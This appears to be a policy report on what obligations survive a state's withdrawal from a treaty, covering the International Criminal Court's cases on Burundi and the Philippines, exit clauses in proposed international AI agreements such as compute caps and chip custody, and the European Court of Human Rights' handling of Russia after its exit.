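The Court has less time to act than the exit dates suggest. US sanctions will take effect ten weeks before Niger leaves, and Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026) reports that they could cripple the Court's work. The Court also has no elected Prosecutor. Member states removed Karim Khan in July 2026 after disciplinary proceedings, and the Assembly of States Parties' *Press Releases* show that the procedure for electing a successor began only on 27 October. The deputy prosecutors can act in the meantime, but under threat of sanctions they might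 prefer to let a new Prosecutor decide whether to open an examination of a departing state.

No state appears to have publicly referred Niger, Burkina Faso or Chad by early December 2026, and the Prosecutor does not appear to have announced an examination of any of them. Public proposals have focused on membership. The Coalition urged all five governments to take back their notices, and Kersten called for an emergency session of the Assembly and a drive to recruit new members. Recruiting members would help the Court in other ways, but it would not preserve the Court's power over crimes in Niger, whereas a referral by one willing government would.

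Once a state has left, the Security Council could still refer it to the Court, but this is very unlikely at present. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a referral, and in November 2026 their leaders jointly called for limits on the Court's jurisdiction.

A former member could also accept the court's jurisdiction under Article 12(3), as Ukraine did years before it joined in 2025. In Niger, probably only a new government would do this, and its declaration could cover the junta's years in power.

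The Court would still have jurisdiction over some crimes without either step, because part of the crime takes place in a country that is still a member. Myanmar never joined the Court, but its army drove Rohingya people into Bangladesh, which had joined, so the Court has jurisdiction over their deportation. If Burkinabè forces drove villagers into Ghana or Benin in 2028, the Court could investigate that deportation too, but not killings that took place entirely within Burkina Faso.

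### Would the proposed amendments shrink what survives?

The United States has offered the Court's members a way to avoid the sanctions. It wants them to amend the Statute so that the Court can never try citizens of a state that has not joined, wherever the crime took place, according to Kersten's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court's jurisdiction* (Justice in Conflict, 2026). Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, said the United States also wants immunity for heads of state and an end to the investigation in Palestine. In their November declaration, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin called for an exemption for sitting heads of state.

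According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Open Letter* (2026), several members were reportedly considering concessions through amendments or Assembly resolutions. The Assembly did not adopt the US demands. On 7 December it unanimously created a contact group of up to 11 states to negotiate with non-members, with the priority of getting sanctions lifted. The group cannot make decisions for the other members. The proposals could still return before April, and each would affect departing states differently.

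An exemption for non-members' citizens could do the most damage, depending on whether it covers people whose state is outside the treaty when the Court acts or when the crime was committed. Because a state that leaves becomes a non-member, the first version would protect Malian and Venezuelan suspects from mid-2027, even for crimes committed at home during membership. Article 127(2) would still preserve investigations, but there would be almost nobody left to prosecute. Under the second version, the Court could still prosecute past crimes. Either version would end the Court's power over deportations like the one into Ghana or Benin. The phrase "has not joined" does not settle which version applies, since a former member did join. Negotiators who used it would repeat the ambiguity in Article 12(2).

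Immunity for sitting heads of state would be narrower. It would postpone a case until the leader left office, so it would not have protected Duterte, who was already out of office. For a military ruler with no fixed term, the delay could last a lifetime. But the Prosecutor could still open an investigation before the state's withdrawal took effect and pursue the ruler's subordinates.

Closing an investigation could be the hardest concession to reverse. While a state is a member, the Prosecutor can close an investigation and later open another. But if the Prosecutor closed the Venezuela investigation and the country then left, the Court might no longer have a matter under consideration. The Prosecutor is independent, so the Assembly cannot order a closure, but a resolution endorsing one would add to the pressure.

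Amendments of this kind cannot take effect before the five states leave. Members must first adopt an amendment by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. Seven-eighths of them must then accept it, and it takes effect a year later. The number of acceptances needed will fall from 110 to 104 if all seven departing states leave and no state joins. An amendment that takes effect after the five leave could still affect pending cases, because Article 24 gives a suspect the benefit of any more favourable change in the applicable law before final judgment. Whether that includes a change to the Court's jurisdiction is debatable, but defence lawyers would certainly argue that it does.

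A resolution could have an effect much sooner, because members could use it to declare how they understand the existing text, and judges may take such an agreement into account when they interpret a treaty. The International Commission of Jurists and its co-signatories therefore asked states to reject reinterpretation by the Assembly as well as formal amendments. States that want to keep what Article 127(2) preserves would have to insist that any new limit not apply to crimes committed while a former member was still in the treaty.

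## Whether surviving duties are carried out

Burundi clearly has a duty to help with the investigation that the Court's judges authorised two days before it left, but it refuses. The Philippines may have had no duty to help, yet it surrendered a former president six years after leaving. People often confuse three separate questions: whether the Court may still judge a crime, whether a former member still has to cooperate, and whether it actually does so.

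The Court has no police, so every arrest depends on a government. In April 2026, it ruled only that it had jurisdiction to try Rodrigo Duterte. The appeals judges did not have to decide whether the Philippines had been obliged to surrender him, because he had already been in The Hague for 13 months.

### The arrest of Rodrigo Duterte

When the judges authorised the investigation in September 2021, Duterte's government said it would not cooperate and would keep investigators out of the country. Ferdinand Marcos Jr succeeded him in June 2022, and Duterte's daughter Sara, who had campaigned alongside Marcos, became vice president. Marcos kept Duterte's position that the Court had no jurisdiction and that the country's own justice system worked. By 2024 his government was saying it could not stop the Court's investigators from working in the Philippines but would not help them.

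The alliance between the two families collapsed that year. Sara Duterte left the cabinet in June 2024, and in February 2025 the House of Representatives, where Marcos's allies had a majority, impeached her. The government's position on the Court had also begun to shift. In November 2024 Marcos's executive secretary, Lucas Bersamin, said that if the Court sent a request through Interpol, the government would feel obliged to honour it.

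The International Criminal Court's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026) gives the main dates of Duterte's arrest and transfer. The judges issued the warrant in secret on 7 March 2025 and made it public on 11 March. Police arrested him that day at Manila's airport as he returned from Hong Kong, and he left on a chartered plane that night. The Court took custody of him on 12 March.

The Manila Bulletin (2025) reported that the Court had sent its arrest order through Interpol. Interpol passes requests between national police forces but does not arrest anyone, and each country decides what legal force to give Interpol's notices. The route was politically convenient because Marcos could say that the police were helping Interpol, which the Philippines belongs to, rather than a court it had left.

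The government also needed a basis in Philippine law. According to the Inquirer, the Justice Department relied on section 17 of Republic Act 9851, the 2009 law on crimes against humanity. Under that section, if an international court is already dealing with a crime, the authorities may drop their own investigation and surrender the suspect. The section does not depend on membership of the Court, so the government could hand Duterte over while still denying that the Court had jurisdiction.

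This position was awkward for the government to defend because the Solicitor General, who normally represents it, had long argued that the ICC had no jurisdiction. The Solicitor General declined to represent the officials whom Duterte's children sued, so the Justice Department took over and argued that surrendering Duterte was a political matter beyond judicial review, according to Malaya (2025).

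Duterte's case has since reached trial. On 23 April 2026, the day after he lost his appeal on jurisdiction, a Pre-Trial Chamber confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity. The prosecution had alleged at least 76 murders, some from when he was mayor of Davao City and the rest from his presidency. His lawyers had argued that cognitive decline made him unfit for trial, but a panel of experts unanimously found that he could follow the proceedings and instruct his lawyers. Marcos's press officer said that the government welcomed and respected the decision to confirm the charges. This was a warmer response than any the government had given before, but it did not say that it accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

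The trial opened on 30 November 2026, and Duterte, now 81, denied all the charges (*Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial*, 2026). No verdict is expected before 2028 (*Ex-Philippine leader Duterte faces ICC murder trial*, The Straits Times, 2026).

### Did the Philippines have to surrender him?

The wording of Article 127(2) suggests that the Philippines' duty to cooperate did not survive its withdrawal. The cooperation clause covers only investigations and proceedings that began before a state left, and the Court had opened only a preliminary examination when the Philippines did so. The judges in the Burundi case had remarked that members have no duty to cooperate at that stage.

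Other parts of the treaty support this answer. Article 86 places the general duty to cooperate on States Parties. Under Article 87(5), the Court may only "invite" a state outside the treaty to help. If the Philippines was simply a non-member in March 2025, the request for Duterte's arrest was an invitation it could decline.

One could argue from the word "proceedings" that the Philippines did have a duty. The majority in the April 2026 appeal treated the preliminary examination and the investigation as parts of one procedure. If that procedure began in February 2018, the proceedings that led to Duterte's arrest arguably began during Philippine membership. But the clause also requires that the state had a duty to cooperate in those proceedings, and such a duty is hard to identify during the preliminary examination.

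A lawyer could rely instead on the first sentence of Article 127(2), and argue that the Philippines took on the duty when it joined in 2011 and had to fulfill it when the Court asked for Duterte to be handed over. Justice Marvic Leonen's 2021 remarks on surviving obligations offer some support, but he did not say whether those obligations included helping with an investigation that had not yet begun. The argument would also make the cooperation clause almost redundant.

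The Court's surviving jurisdiction over a matter is less useful if the state holding the suspects can ignore it, but it still has some use. The Court often has jurisdiction over people whose own governments have no duty to cooperate with it, and it relies on other states to arrest them.

Probably the treaty did not require the surrender and Philippine law only permitted it, but no court has decided the point. The surrender is poor evidence of a duty because the government was denying the Court's jurisdiction at the time.

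The answer also affects the rights of the person arrested. Article 59 requires a state to bring a suspect promptly before one of its own judges, who checks that the warrant applies to the suspect and that the authorities respected the suspect's rights. Duterte did not get such a hearing. If the Philippines was acting outside the treaty, he would find it harder to claim a right to one, and a former member could surrender a suspect faster than a member lawfully could.

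### The Philippine Supreme Court and the arrest

While Duterte's plane was still in the air, his children asked the Supreme Court for a writ of habeas corpus, an order to release someone held unlawfully. The court dismissed their petitions by nine votes to four, in a ruling dated 11 November 2026 and announced two weeks later. According to *Supreme Court Dismisses Duterte Habeas Corpus Petitions, Declares Issue Moot* (Murcia, 2026), the court reasoned that a Philippine writ has no force in the Netherlands and that Philippine officials "no longer had custody or control over him". The court stressed that it was not ruling the arrest lawful.

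In 2021, the court had also found the challenge to the notice of withdrawal moot. Both times, the government could complete the contested act before the judges ruled on it. Justice Antonio Kho, who dissented in November, warned that if officials can arrest and surrender someone before a court can act, every later case will be "moot by design". According to *SC’s Du30 ruling raises questions* (Murcia, 2026), Kho also wrote that an Interpol request does not by itself give the police power to arrest anyone, and he called the transfer an "extraordinary rendition".

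Leonen voted with the majority and saw no legal barrier to Duterte's prosecution in The Hague. But he thought the same-day transfer had denied Duterte his hearing under Article 59, and the court should have given judges and police clear guidance for the next case, according to Murcia (2026) in *Leonen*.

The criticism of section 17 could matter most in future. Justice Ramon Paul Hernando pointed out that the section gives the power of surrender to "relevant Philippine authorities" without naming them or setting a procedure. Kho would have declared it unconstitutional to the extent that it allows surrender without judicial safeguards. If a majority agreed with Kho, the government would lose its clearest legal basis for helping the Court, and the treaty might not provide another.

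### The warrant for Ronald dela Rosa

The next case is that of Ronald dela Rosa, Duterte's first national police chief and now a senator. The Court issued a secret warrant for him on 6 November 2025 and unsealed it on 11 May 2026. It charges him with the murder of at least 32 people between July 2016 and April 2018, according to ABC News' *Philippines announce bounty on senator wanted by the ICC* (2026). He denies authorising unlawful killings.

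Dela Rosa had stayed away from the Senate for months, but returned on 11 May to vote for a new Senate president. Agents of the National Bureau of Investigation tried to arrest him there. Alan Peter Cayetano, who had been foreign secretary when the Philippines gave notice of withdrawal, won the vote and ordered the Senate's security staff to take dela Rosa into "protective custody". Two days later there was a shooting in the building, and dela Rosa disappeared. JURIST's *Philippines top court rejects senator’s bid to challenge ICC warrant* reports that the government was investigating whether someone had staged the shooting to help him escape.

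He had meanwhile asked the Supreme Court to stop the authorities from arresting him on the ICC's warrant without an order from a Philippine judge. The justices refused on 20 May. MindaNews (2026) quotes their later explanation that the threat to his rights was "more imagined than real", because the Senate's protection had kept the agents from arresting him. That reasoning was odd, because he had left the Senate's protection by the time they gave it.

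The refusal covered only his request for an emergency order. The fact-checking organisation VERA Files notes that the justices left his main petition, on the Court's jurisdiction, undecided. The petition was still pending at the start of November, according to the Daily Tribune's *Muster judicial courage* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed.

In October the government offered 50 million pesos (about $787,000) for information leading to Senator Bato Dela Rosa's capture. Officials have said they would hand him over. *PNP Intensifies Manhunt for Senator Bato Dela Rosa Amid ICC Arrest Warrant* (Villamente, 2026) reported that on 2 December the police were still searching and would not discuss details.

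The Court cannot try Senator Bato Dela Rosa until it has him in custody, as Kristina Conti, a lawyer for drug-war victims, said in *ICC Case Against Senator Bato Dela Rosa Stalled Until Surrender* (Oliquino, 2026). The judges can hold a hearing to confirm charges against someone who has fled, as they did in 2025 for Joseph Kony, the Ugandan rebel leader, but Article 63 requires the accused to be present at trial.

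Marcos's government wants to cooperate in this case but has failed to deliver the suspect for more than six months. A state's cooperation can depend on its legislature, courts and police as well as its president.

### What the Court can do about a refusal

Under Article 87(7), if a State Party fails to comply with a request, the judges may make a formal finding and refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties. If the Security Council referred the situation to the Court, the judges may refer the failure to the Council instead. They cannot do so for Burundi or the Philippines, because the Council referred neither situation.

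The judges may not be able to use Article 87(7) against a former member, because it applies to "a State Party" and Burundi could argue that it no longer is one. The Court's best reply is that Article 127(2) preserves the duty, and that the usual remedy must survive with it. This argument remains untested, because the judges do not appear to have made a public finding against Burundi. To make one, they would need a specific request that Burundi had refused, and any requests for arrest may still be secret. The Philippines may not have had a duty at all, in which case it could not have committed a breach.

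Findings that a state failed to cooperate, and referrals to the Assembly, have produced little even against current members. The judges referred Mongolia to the Assembly in 2024 for failing to arrest Vladimir Putin, and Hungary in 2025 for failing to arrest Benjamin Netanyahu. Neither referral led to an arrest. The Assembly can send letters, hold meetings and put diplomatic pressure on a government, but it cannot fine or expel a member for refusing to cooperate. It has even less influence over a state that has withdrawn.

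A finding may do more to discourage the next breach. ICC judges found in 2017 that South Africa should have arrested Omar al-Bashir. When South Africa hosted a summit in 2023, Putin stayed away and took part by video. South African courts had also ruled against the government over al-Bashir, so the ICC's finding was at most part of the reason.

**Referral to the Security Council** has a worse record. The Council sent the Darfur situation to the Court in 2005, and the judges later reported several states to it for receiving al-Bashir without arresting him. The Council took no measures against any of them. In 2017 the judges decided not to refer South Africa to the Council, partly because earlier referrals had achieved so little.

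**Arrest abroad.** Other members must arrest a suspect who enters their territory, even if the suspect's own government objects. This duty has worked against people whom no powerful state protects. Germany arrested Khaled El Hishri, a Libyan prison official, in July 2025 and later surrendered him. But Italy arrested another Libyan suspect, Osama Njeem, in January 2025 and flew him home two days later. Governments are reluctant to arrest a visiting leader, as Mongolia and Hungary have shown.

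No state appears to have arrested a suspect from Burundi or the Philippines abroad. Duterte was in Hong Kong shortly before his arrest, but China is not a member of the court and had no duty to detain him. Burundian suspects could be arrested in neighbouring Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which are members, but Rwanda is not a member. A secret warrant improves the chances of arrest because the suspect does not know which countries to avoid, but it also means that nobody can publicly press governments to carry it out.

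### Does cooperation depend on a change of government?

Only two states have left the Court, so the evidence is thin.

| Government after the exit | Duty to cooperate | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Burundi, under the same ruling party throughout | Clear | Refused |
| Philippines under Duterte, from September 2021 | Doubtful | Refused |
| Philippines under Marcos, until late 2024 | Doubtful | Refused to help, but did not stop investigators |
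| Philippines under Marcos, since March 2025 | Doubtful | Surrendered Duterte and is searching for dela Rosa |

The Philippine case suggests that a change of government was not enough for surviving duties to be carried out. Marcos had been president for more than two and a half years when the police arrested Duterte, and the two families were allies for most of that time. Burundi fits the obvious reading that surviving duties matter only once somebody else is in power, because a government will not hand over its own leaders. However, Burundi cannot be used to test that reading, since its ruling party has never lost power.

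Even this is uncertain, because the Court did not issue its warrant until March 2025, so Marcos never had to decide whether to surrender Duterte while they were still allies. If a warrant had forced him to choose, he might have refused, as his statements at the time suggested, or he might have turned to the Interpol route earlier.

Cases outside the two former members show a similar pattern. In 2011, Côte d'Ivoire was not yet a member but had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. It surrendered its former president, Laurent Gbagbo, that year, months after his rival Alassane Ouattara took power. Ouattara's government then refused to surrender Gbagbo's wife, Simone. In Sudan, the army overthrew al-Bashir in 2019, but the governments that followed did not send him to The Hague. New leaders may have their own reasons to keep a case at home, including fear of what a trial might reveal about them.

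The search for dela Rosa shows that Duterte's surrender was not an isolated case, but dela Rosa is also a Duterte ally. A warrant for an official Marcos depends on would be a much better test of whether his government is willing to help the Court generally or only against his rivals.

Members do not always fulfil their legal duty to cooperate either. South Africa and Hungary both let wanted leaders leave, so Burundi's refusal should not be blamed on its withdrawal alone. States that leave to avoid an investigation are also the least likely to help with it, so their record probably makes surviving duties look weaker than they would be after a withdrawal for another reason.

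The law still mattered in the Philippines because Section 17 let a willing government act quickly without rejoining the Court or asking Congress for new powers. Burundi's duty has no end date, so a future government there could carry it out without reversing the withdrawal. Philippine help may not last, however. Marcos's term ends in June 2028, and his successor could call off the search for dela Rosa or stop helping the Court to reach witnesses, but could not bring Duterte home without the Court's agreement.

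## What existing and proposed AI agreements say about leaving

No treaty specifically about AI was in force in early December 2026, so no state has yet had to work out what it would still owe after leaving one. The European Union's AI Act binds member states as EU law, so a state can escape it only by leaving the Union. In 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement that either country could abandon without notice. The only written exit terms for AI agreements are in one signed treaty that has not taken effect and in researchers' proposals.

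### The Council of Europe's convention

The signed treaty is a framework convention meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened it for signature in September 2024. Under Article 30, five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify it before it takes effect. After two years it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Canada and Japan, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). But the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

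Article 35 lets a party leave at any time without giving reasons. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the organisation received the notification, so the notice period is always between three and four months. For example, if the organisation received a notification on 10 March 2030, the state would leave on 1 July. The convention has no other terms on leaving, and it does not deal with breaches from the period of membership, reviews still open on the exit date, or the AI systems a state keeps.

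The general law of treaties fills part of this gap, because a former party remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. A state must file its first report on how it applies the convention within two years of joining. If it never files and leaves in the third year, it has broken the treaty, but the other parties have no obvious way to pursue the breach, because Article 29 covers only disputes between parties and sends them to negotiation.

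Article 58 of the European Convention on Human Rights, another Council of Europe treaty, was a better model for the AI convention. The article, reproduced in Lexploria's *Article 58 denunciation*, requires six months' notice. Unlike the AI convention, it also provides that leaving does not release a state from its obligations for acts it committed before the exit date.

The omission would matter more in a treaty that limited AI development. This one does not cover national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and leaves out most research on systems that are not yet available for use. Leaving it would therefore give a state little new freedom to build dangerous AI.

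### The 2023 compute-cap draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty that would ban any AI system whose development took more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the individual calculations that chips perform). It would also require states to regulate systems above 10²¹.

Its exit clause comes from arms control treaties. A state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must describe those events in its notice to the UN Secretary-General, and its withdrawal takes effect six months after the notice arrives. Since each state judges its own supreme interests, the condition rules out few withdrawals. The statement of reasons is more useful, because the other parties then have six months to answer the complaint or remove its cause. Miotti did not explain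 the choice of six months, which is about twice the notice required by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, two treaties the draft drew on.

The draft has no provision on past breaches, unfinished inquiries or the AI systems a departing state keeps. It also creates no body to conduct inquiries; the parties only promise to negotiate one. The lack of a rule on retained systems is the most surprising gap, because Article II forbids states even to possess an AI system above the limit. That ban would end when a state left, so a state could build such a system in secret, give notice, and own it lawfully six months later.

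The usual objection to a compute cap is that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. Miotti accepted this, called the thresholds "imperfect proxies" in the treaty, and provided for a review at least once a year. The cap would have had to fall quickly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that took 10²⁴ operations in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10²² in late 2026. Each reduction in the cap could give some government a new reason to leave.

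### Giving up the chips before leaving

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Their November 2025 paper includes a full draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research that makes AI more capable. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring, and an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

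Article XV repeats the "supreme interests" test but does not ask the withdrawing state to describe the events behind its decision. During the 12-month notice period, the state must cooperate with efforts to certify that, once outside, it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI. In particular, it must move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of its territory into custody approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. According to the proposal, these terms go beyond anything readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

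A former member also remains exposed to "Protective Actions" under Article XII. Any party may take them against any state, inside or outside the treaty, on credible evidence that the state is working toward superintelligence or is about to. They include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, parties must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. An action must be necessary and proportionate, and it may not be a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. The state taking the action must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the Executive Council reviews whether that state followed the rules.

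Using force against a former member would have a doubtful legal basis. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments deny that it permits pre-emptive strikes. Members also promise each other not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action, but a state that has left could argue that this promise ended with its membership.

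Article XV does not make withdrawal depend on certification. A state could give notice, turn the inspectors away, keep its chips and apparently still be out twelve months later. It would have broken the treaty in its last year as a party, but the draft's only remedy is Article XII, so the other parties would have to impose sanctions, use force or do nothing.

The draft also has no provision for past breaches or unfinished inquiries. Article XI lets the Executive Council respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, requiring the state to give up hardware or calling for sanctions. However, the procedure is written for disputes between parties. Short deadlines make this less of a problem than it would be at the International Criminal Court. A party accused of a violation has five days to explain itself and must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call, so most inquiries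 could finish within the notice year.

A secret training run that came to light two years after the exit would be harder to deal with. Other states could treat it as evidence of a present danger, but the draft does not say that the former member would be accountable for it. A footnote comes closest, suggesting that parties explore extending the Rome Statute's definition of crimes against humanity to cover deliberate attempts by researchers to build superintelligence.

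The terms would be weakest against China and the United States, the two states that matter most. Challenge inspections need a consensus of the Executive Council, so either state could give notice and then veto inspections of its own sites until the day it left. The other could still use its own intelligence services, and Article XII does not require the Council's permission in advance. Smaller members have less protection because the Council can amend the treaty without them, so it could lengthen the notice period or add conditions for leaving. The Rome Statute lets a state that rejects certain amendments withdraw at once, but this draft has no equivalent.

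Article XV would also make it harder for a country to change its mind about leaving. Hungary took back its notice to the International Criminal Court four days before the exit date and lost nothing by giving it. Under Article XV, a new government in the same position would find that its predecessor had already exported or destroyed the country's chips. Holding the chips in custody abroad would make a late reversal much easier than destroying them, which is a good reason to prefer custody.

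The paper concedes that governments currently lack the political will to sign such a treaty. It argues that this could change once leaders understood the risk, since even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. It proposes starting with transparency measures and adding limits in stages.

They also address an objection that is more relevant to exit. As long as the chips exist, a state that defied the agreement could build superintelligence quickly, whereas without chips or chip factories it might need a decade or more. They answer that strong verification and a willingness to enforce should be enough, and that keeping the chips lets people keep using today's AI. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but leave them out in favour of what they call minimal deterrence. Their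 answer is reasonable for a small state but much less convincing for a departing superpower, because enforcement would then mean threatening a nuclear-armed country.

### How Finke arrives at four months

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, worries instead about a state that never joined. The paper assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement capping training computation, while a country outside it has a much smaller but real ability to build frontier AI. It also assumes that signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

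The proposed agreement lasts five years. During that time a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap, and these conditions cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions within the five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state may leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice.

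Finke bases the four-month notice period on the time it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines an outsider that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre to house them. Signatories need to be free of the cap soon enough to stay ahead. Finke assumes the cap is roughly what a single US data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took about four, and Finke uses the shorter figure.

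A four-month notice period is fairly short but not unusual. It falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in a survey of 86 international agreements by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau. The survey does not show that four months is the right length for AI agreements.

Suppose the outsider starts building on 1 January and finishes on 1 May. With four months' notice, a signatory that gives notice on 1 January is free of the cap on 1 May. If it takes two months to notice the building, it is free on 1 July, and the outsider has had two months to train. That may do little harm, because the signatory already has large data centres and a lead. With 12 months' notice, even a signatory that gave notice on 1 January would still be under the cap for eight months after the outsider had finished building.

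Finke acknowledges that the figure depends on two conditions. The first is that signatories can't prevent or predict the outsider's build-up, which might not be true if they monitored chips on a large scale. The second is that construction times don't fall, but they could if the cap applied to smaller data centres. This second condition seriously limits the figure's use elsewhere. At the 10²⁴ cap in the other two drafts, about 1,000 H100 chips running at ordinary efficiency could complete a forbidden run in roughly a month. An outsider could install that many in an existing building, so there might be no construction to see.

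The main objection to Finke's clause is that states will argue over whether the circumstances were extraordinary, as they still do over North Korea's departure from the nuclear treaty. The paper raises this objection but leaves how to handle a disputed exit outside its scope. It rates withdrawal for extraordinary events low on two of its tests: whether a condition tracks the real level of risk and whether others can verify that it has been met.

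Finke includes the withdrawal clause anyway because a state with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat, and because the agreement has a capable non-signatory. Without that non-signatory, Finke would recommend no withdrawal clause. The paper cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which no party could leave for about 14 years, although several had violated it in spirit or in full before Japan gave notice.

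Even without the clause, a state might be able to withdraw. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention sometimes lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider catching up could qualify. But Article 62 covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had discussed this danger would find it hard to say they had not foreseen it. An express clause is safer for a state that wants to be sure it can respond.

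### Why the notice periods differ

| Agreement | Grounds for leaving | Notice | Liability for past breaches | Continuing inquiries | Limits on what the leaver keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute, Article 127 | None needed | At least 1 year | Obligations from membership survive | Continue if already under consideration | No provision |
| Council of Europe convention | None needed | 3 to 4 months | No provision | No provision | No provision |
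| Miotti | Supreme interests, with a statement of events | 6 months | No provision | No provision | No provision |
| Scher and colleagues | Supreme interests | 12 months | No provision | No provision | Must give up or disable large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |
| Finke | Extraordinary circumstances | 4 months | No provision | No provision | No provision |

The Rome Statute and the superintelligence draft both require about a year's notice before a state leaves, but for different reasons. A government might leave the International Criminal Court to evade an inquiry, and the year gives the Prosecutor time to open one that can continue after the exit. The superintelligence draft is meant to stop a state from leaving with the means to build something catastrophic. Inspectors need the year to find the state's chips, remove them and check that none are left. The draft does not extend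 their access beyond that year.

Finke's notice period is short because the danger comes from outside the agreement. Each extra month of notice would give the outsider more time to catch up while the signatories wait.

The two AI proposals also differ on what should happen to the departing state's chips. Scher and colleagues would take them away, while Finke's signatory is leaving so that it can use them. This difference comes from a factual disagreement about whether a coalition could stop outsiders from building frontier AI. If it could, Finke's scenario would not arise, and a year's notice would do the signatories little harm. If it could not, a signatory that obeyed Article XV would disarm just as a rival was catching up, and most governments would probably break the treaty first.

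No single notice period guards against all three dangers, but a treaty could set different periods for different duties. It could release a state from the cap on training after four months and still require that state to admit inspectors and account for its chips for several years. None of the three drafts sets separate periods for these duties.

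## Holding a former member to account for past conduct under an AI agreement

None of the AI agreements drafted so far clearly lets anyone investigate a breach after the state that committed it has left. Under the general law of treaties that state is still responsible, but this helps little if no institution can establish what happened and rule on it. Other treaties deal with former members in three ways, and a drafter could adapt any of them.

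### Three survival clauses and their record

When a state leaves the International Criminal Court, Article 127(2) of the Rome Statute preserves "any matter which was already under consideration", so what survives depends on how much the Court had done by then. The Court's appeals judges held that a public preliminary examination is enough, but the Court generally cannot pursue a crime that nobody noticed before the state left.

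Under Article 58 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that leaves keeps its obligations "in respect of any act" that it performed before the exit date and that could violate the Convention. This holds even if nobody had opened a case by that date. Only two states have left, and neither cooperated afterwards.

Greece's military government gave notice of withdrawal in December 1969, as other governments prepared to expel it from the Council of Europe over torture and other abuses. Denmark, Norway and Sweden brought a new case against Greece during the notice period. Greece objected that the Convention's institutions no longer had power over it, although the clause plainly gave them that power. It took no part in the proceedings, and the case went no further after democracy returned and Greece rejoined in 1974.

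Russia is a much bigger test. The Council of Europe expelled it on 16 March 2022, and six days later the European Court of Human Rights (2022) resolved that Russia would remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights until 16 September. The Court could still rule on complaints already pending. There were 17,450 of these when Russia ceased to be a party, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022). The Court could also accept new complaints about events before that date, as Agence Europe's *Russia is no longer State Party to European Convention on Human Rights* reported.

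The Court used this power extensively. The Insider reports that, excluding complaints about armed conflicts, the Court received about 2,100 new applications after the exit and gave judgment in about 14,500 cases. In 2025 alone, it delivered 156 judgments on Russia and found at least one violation in 153 of them, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Russia* (2026). The judges did this without help from Russia, which had stopped answering the Court's letters in March 2022.

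Russia has not carried out these judgments. A June 2022 law barred enforcement of any that became final after 15 March that year. Vaughan's report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, *How to ensure the implementation of judgments*, puts the unpaid compensation at over €3.3 billion, including interest. The number of judgments awaiting full implementation has risen from 2,129 when Russia left to 3,025. Leaving doesn't explain all of this, because Russia refused to pay in cases about armed conflicts and the Yukos oil company while it was still a member.

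In July 2026 the Court also dropped 879 of the complaints without finding them unfounded. It used a provision for cases where continuing is "no longer justified", and said it wanted to concentrate its limited resources on the most significant cases, according to Meduza's *Europe’s human rights court drops 879 Russian complaints* (2026). It can restore the complaints if circumstances change, and it is still examining about 5,700 that concern armed conflicts.

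Maxim Olenichev, a lawyer who handled six of the dropped complaints, told Meduza that the Court could have decided them with little work, in rulings of no more than 15 paragraphs. He thought such rulings useful even if Russia ignored them, because they document abuses, support asylum claims and create debts that grow with interest. Another lawyer, who works in Russia and spoke anonymously, thought they made almost no practical difference. Article 58 preserved the Court's power to rule but did not provide the money and staff to do so, and Russia no longer contributes to the budget.

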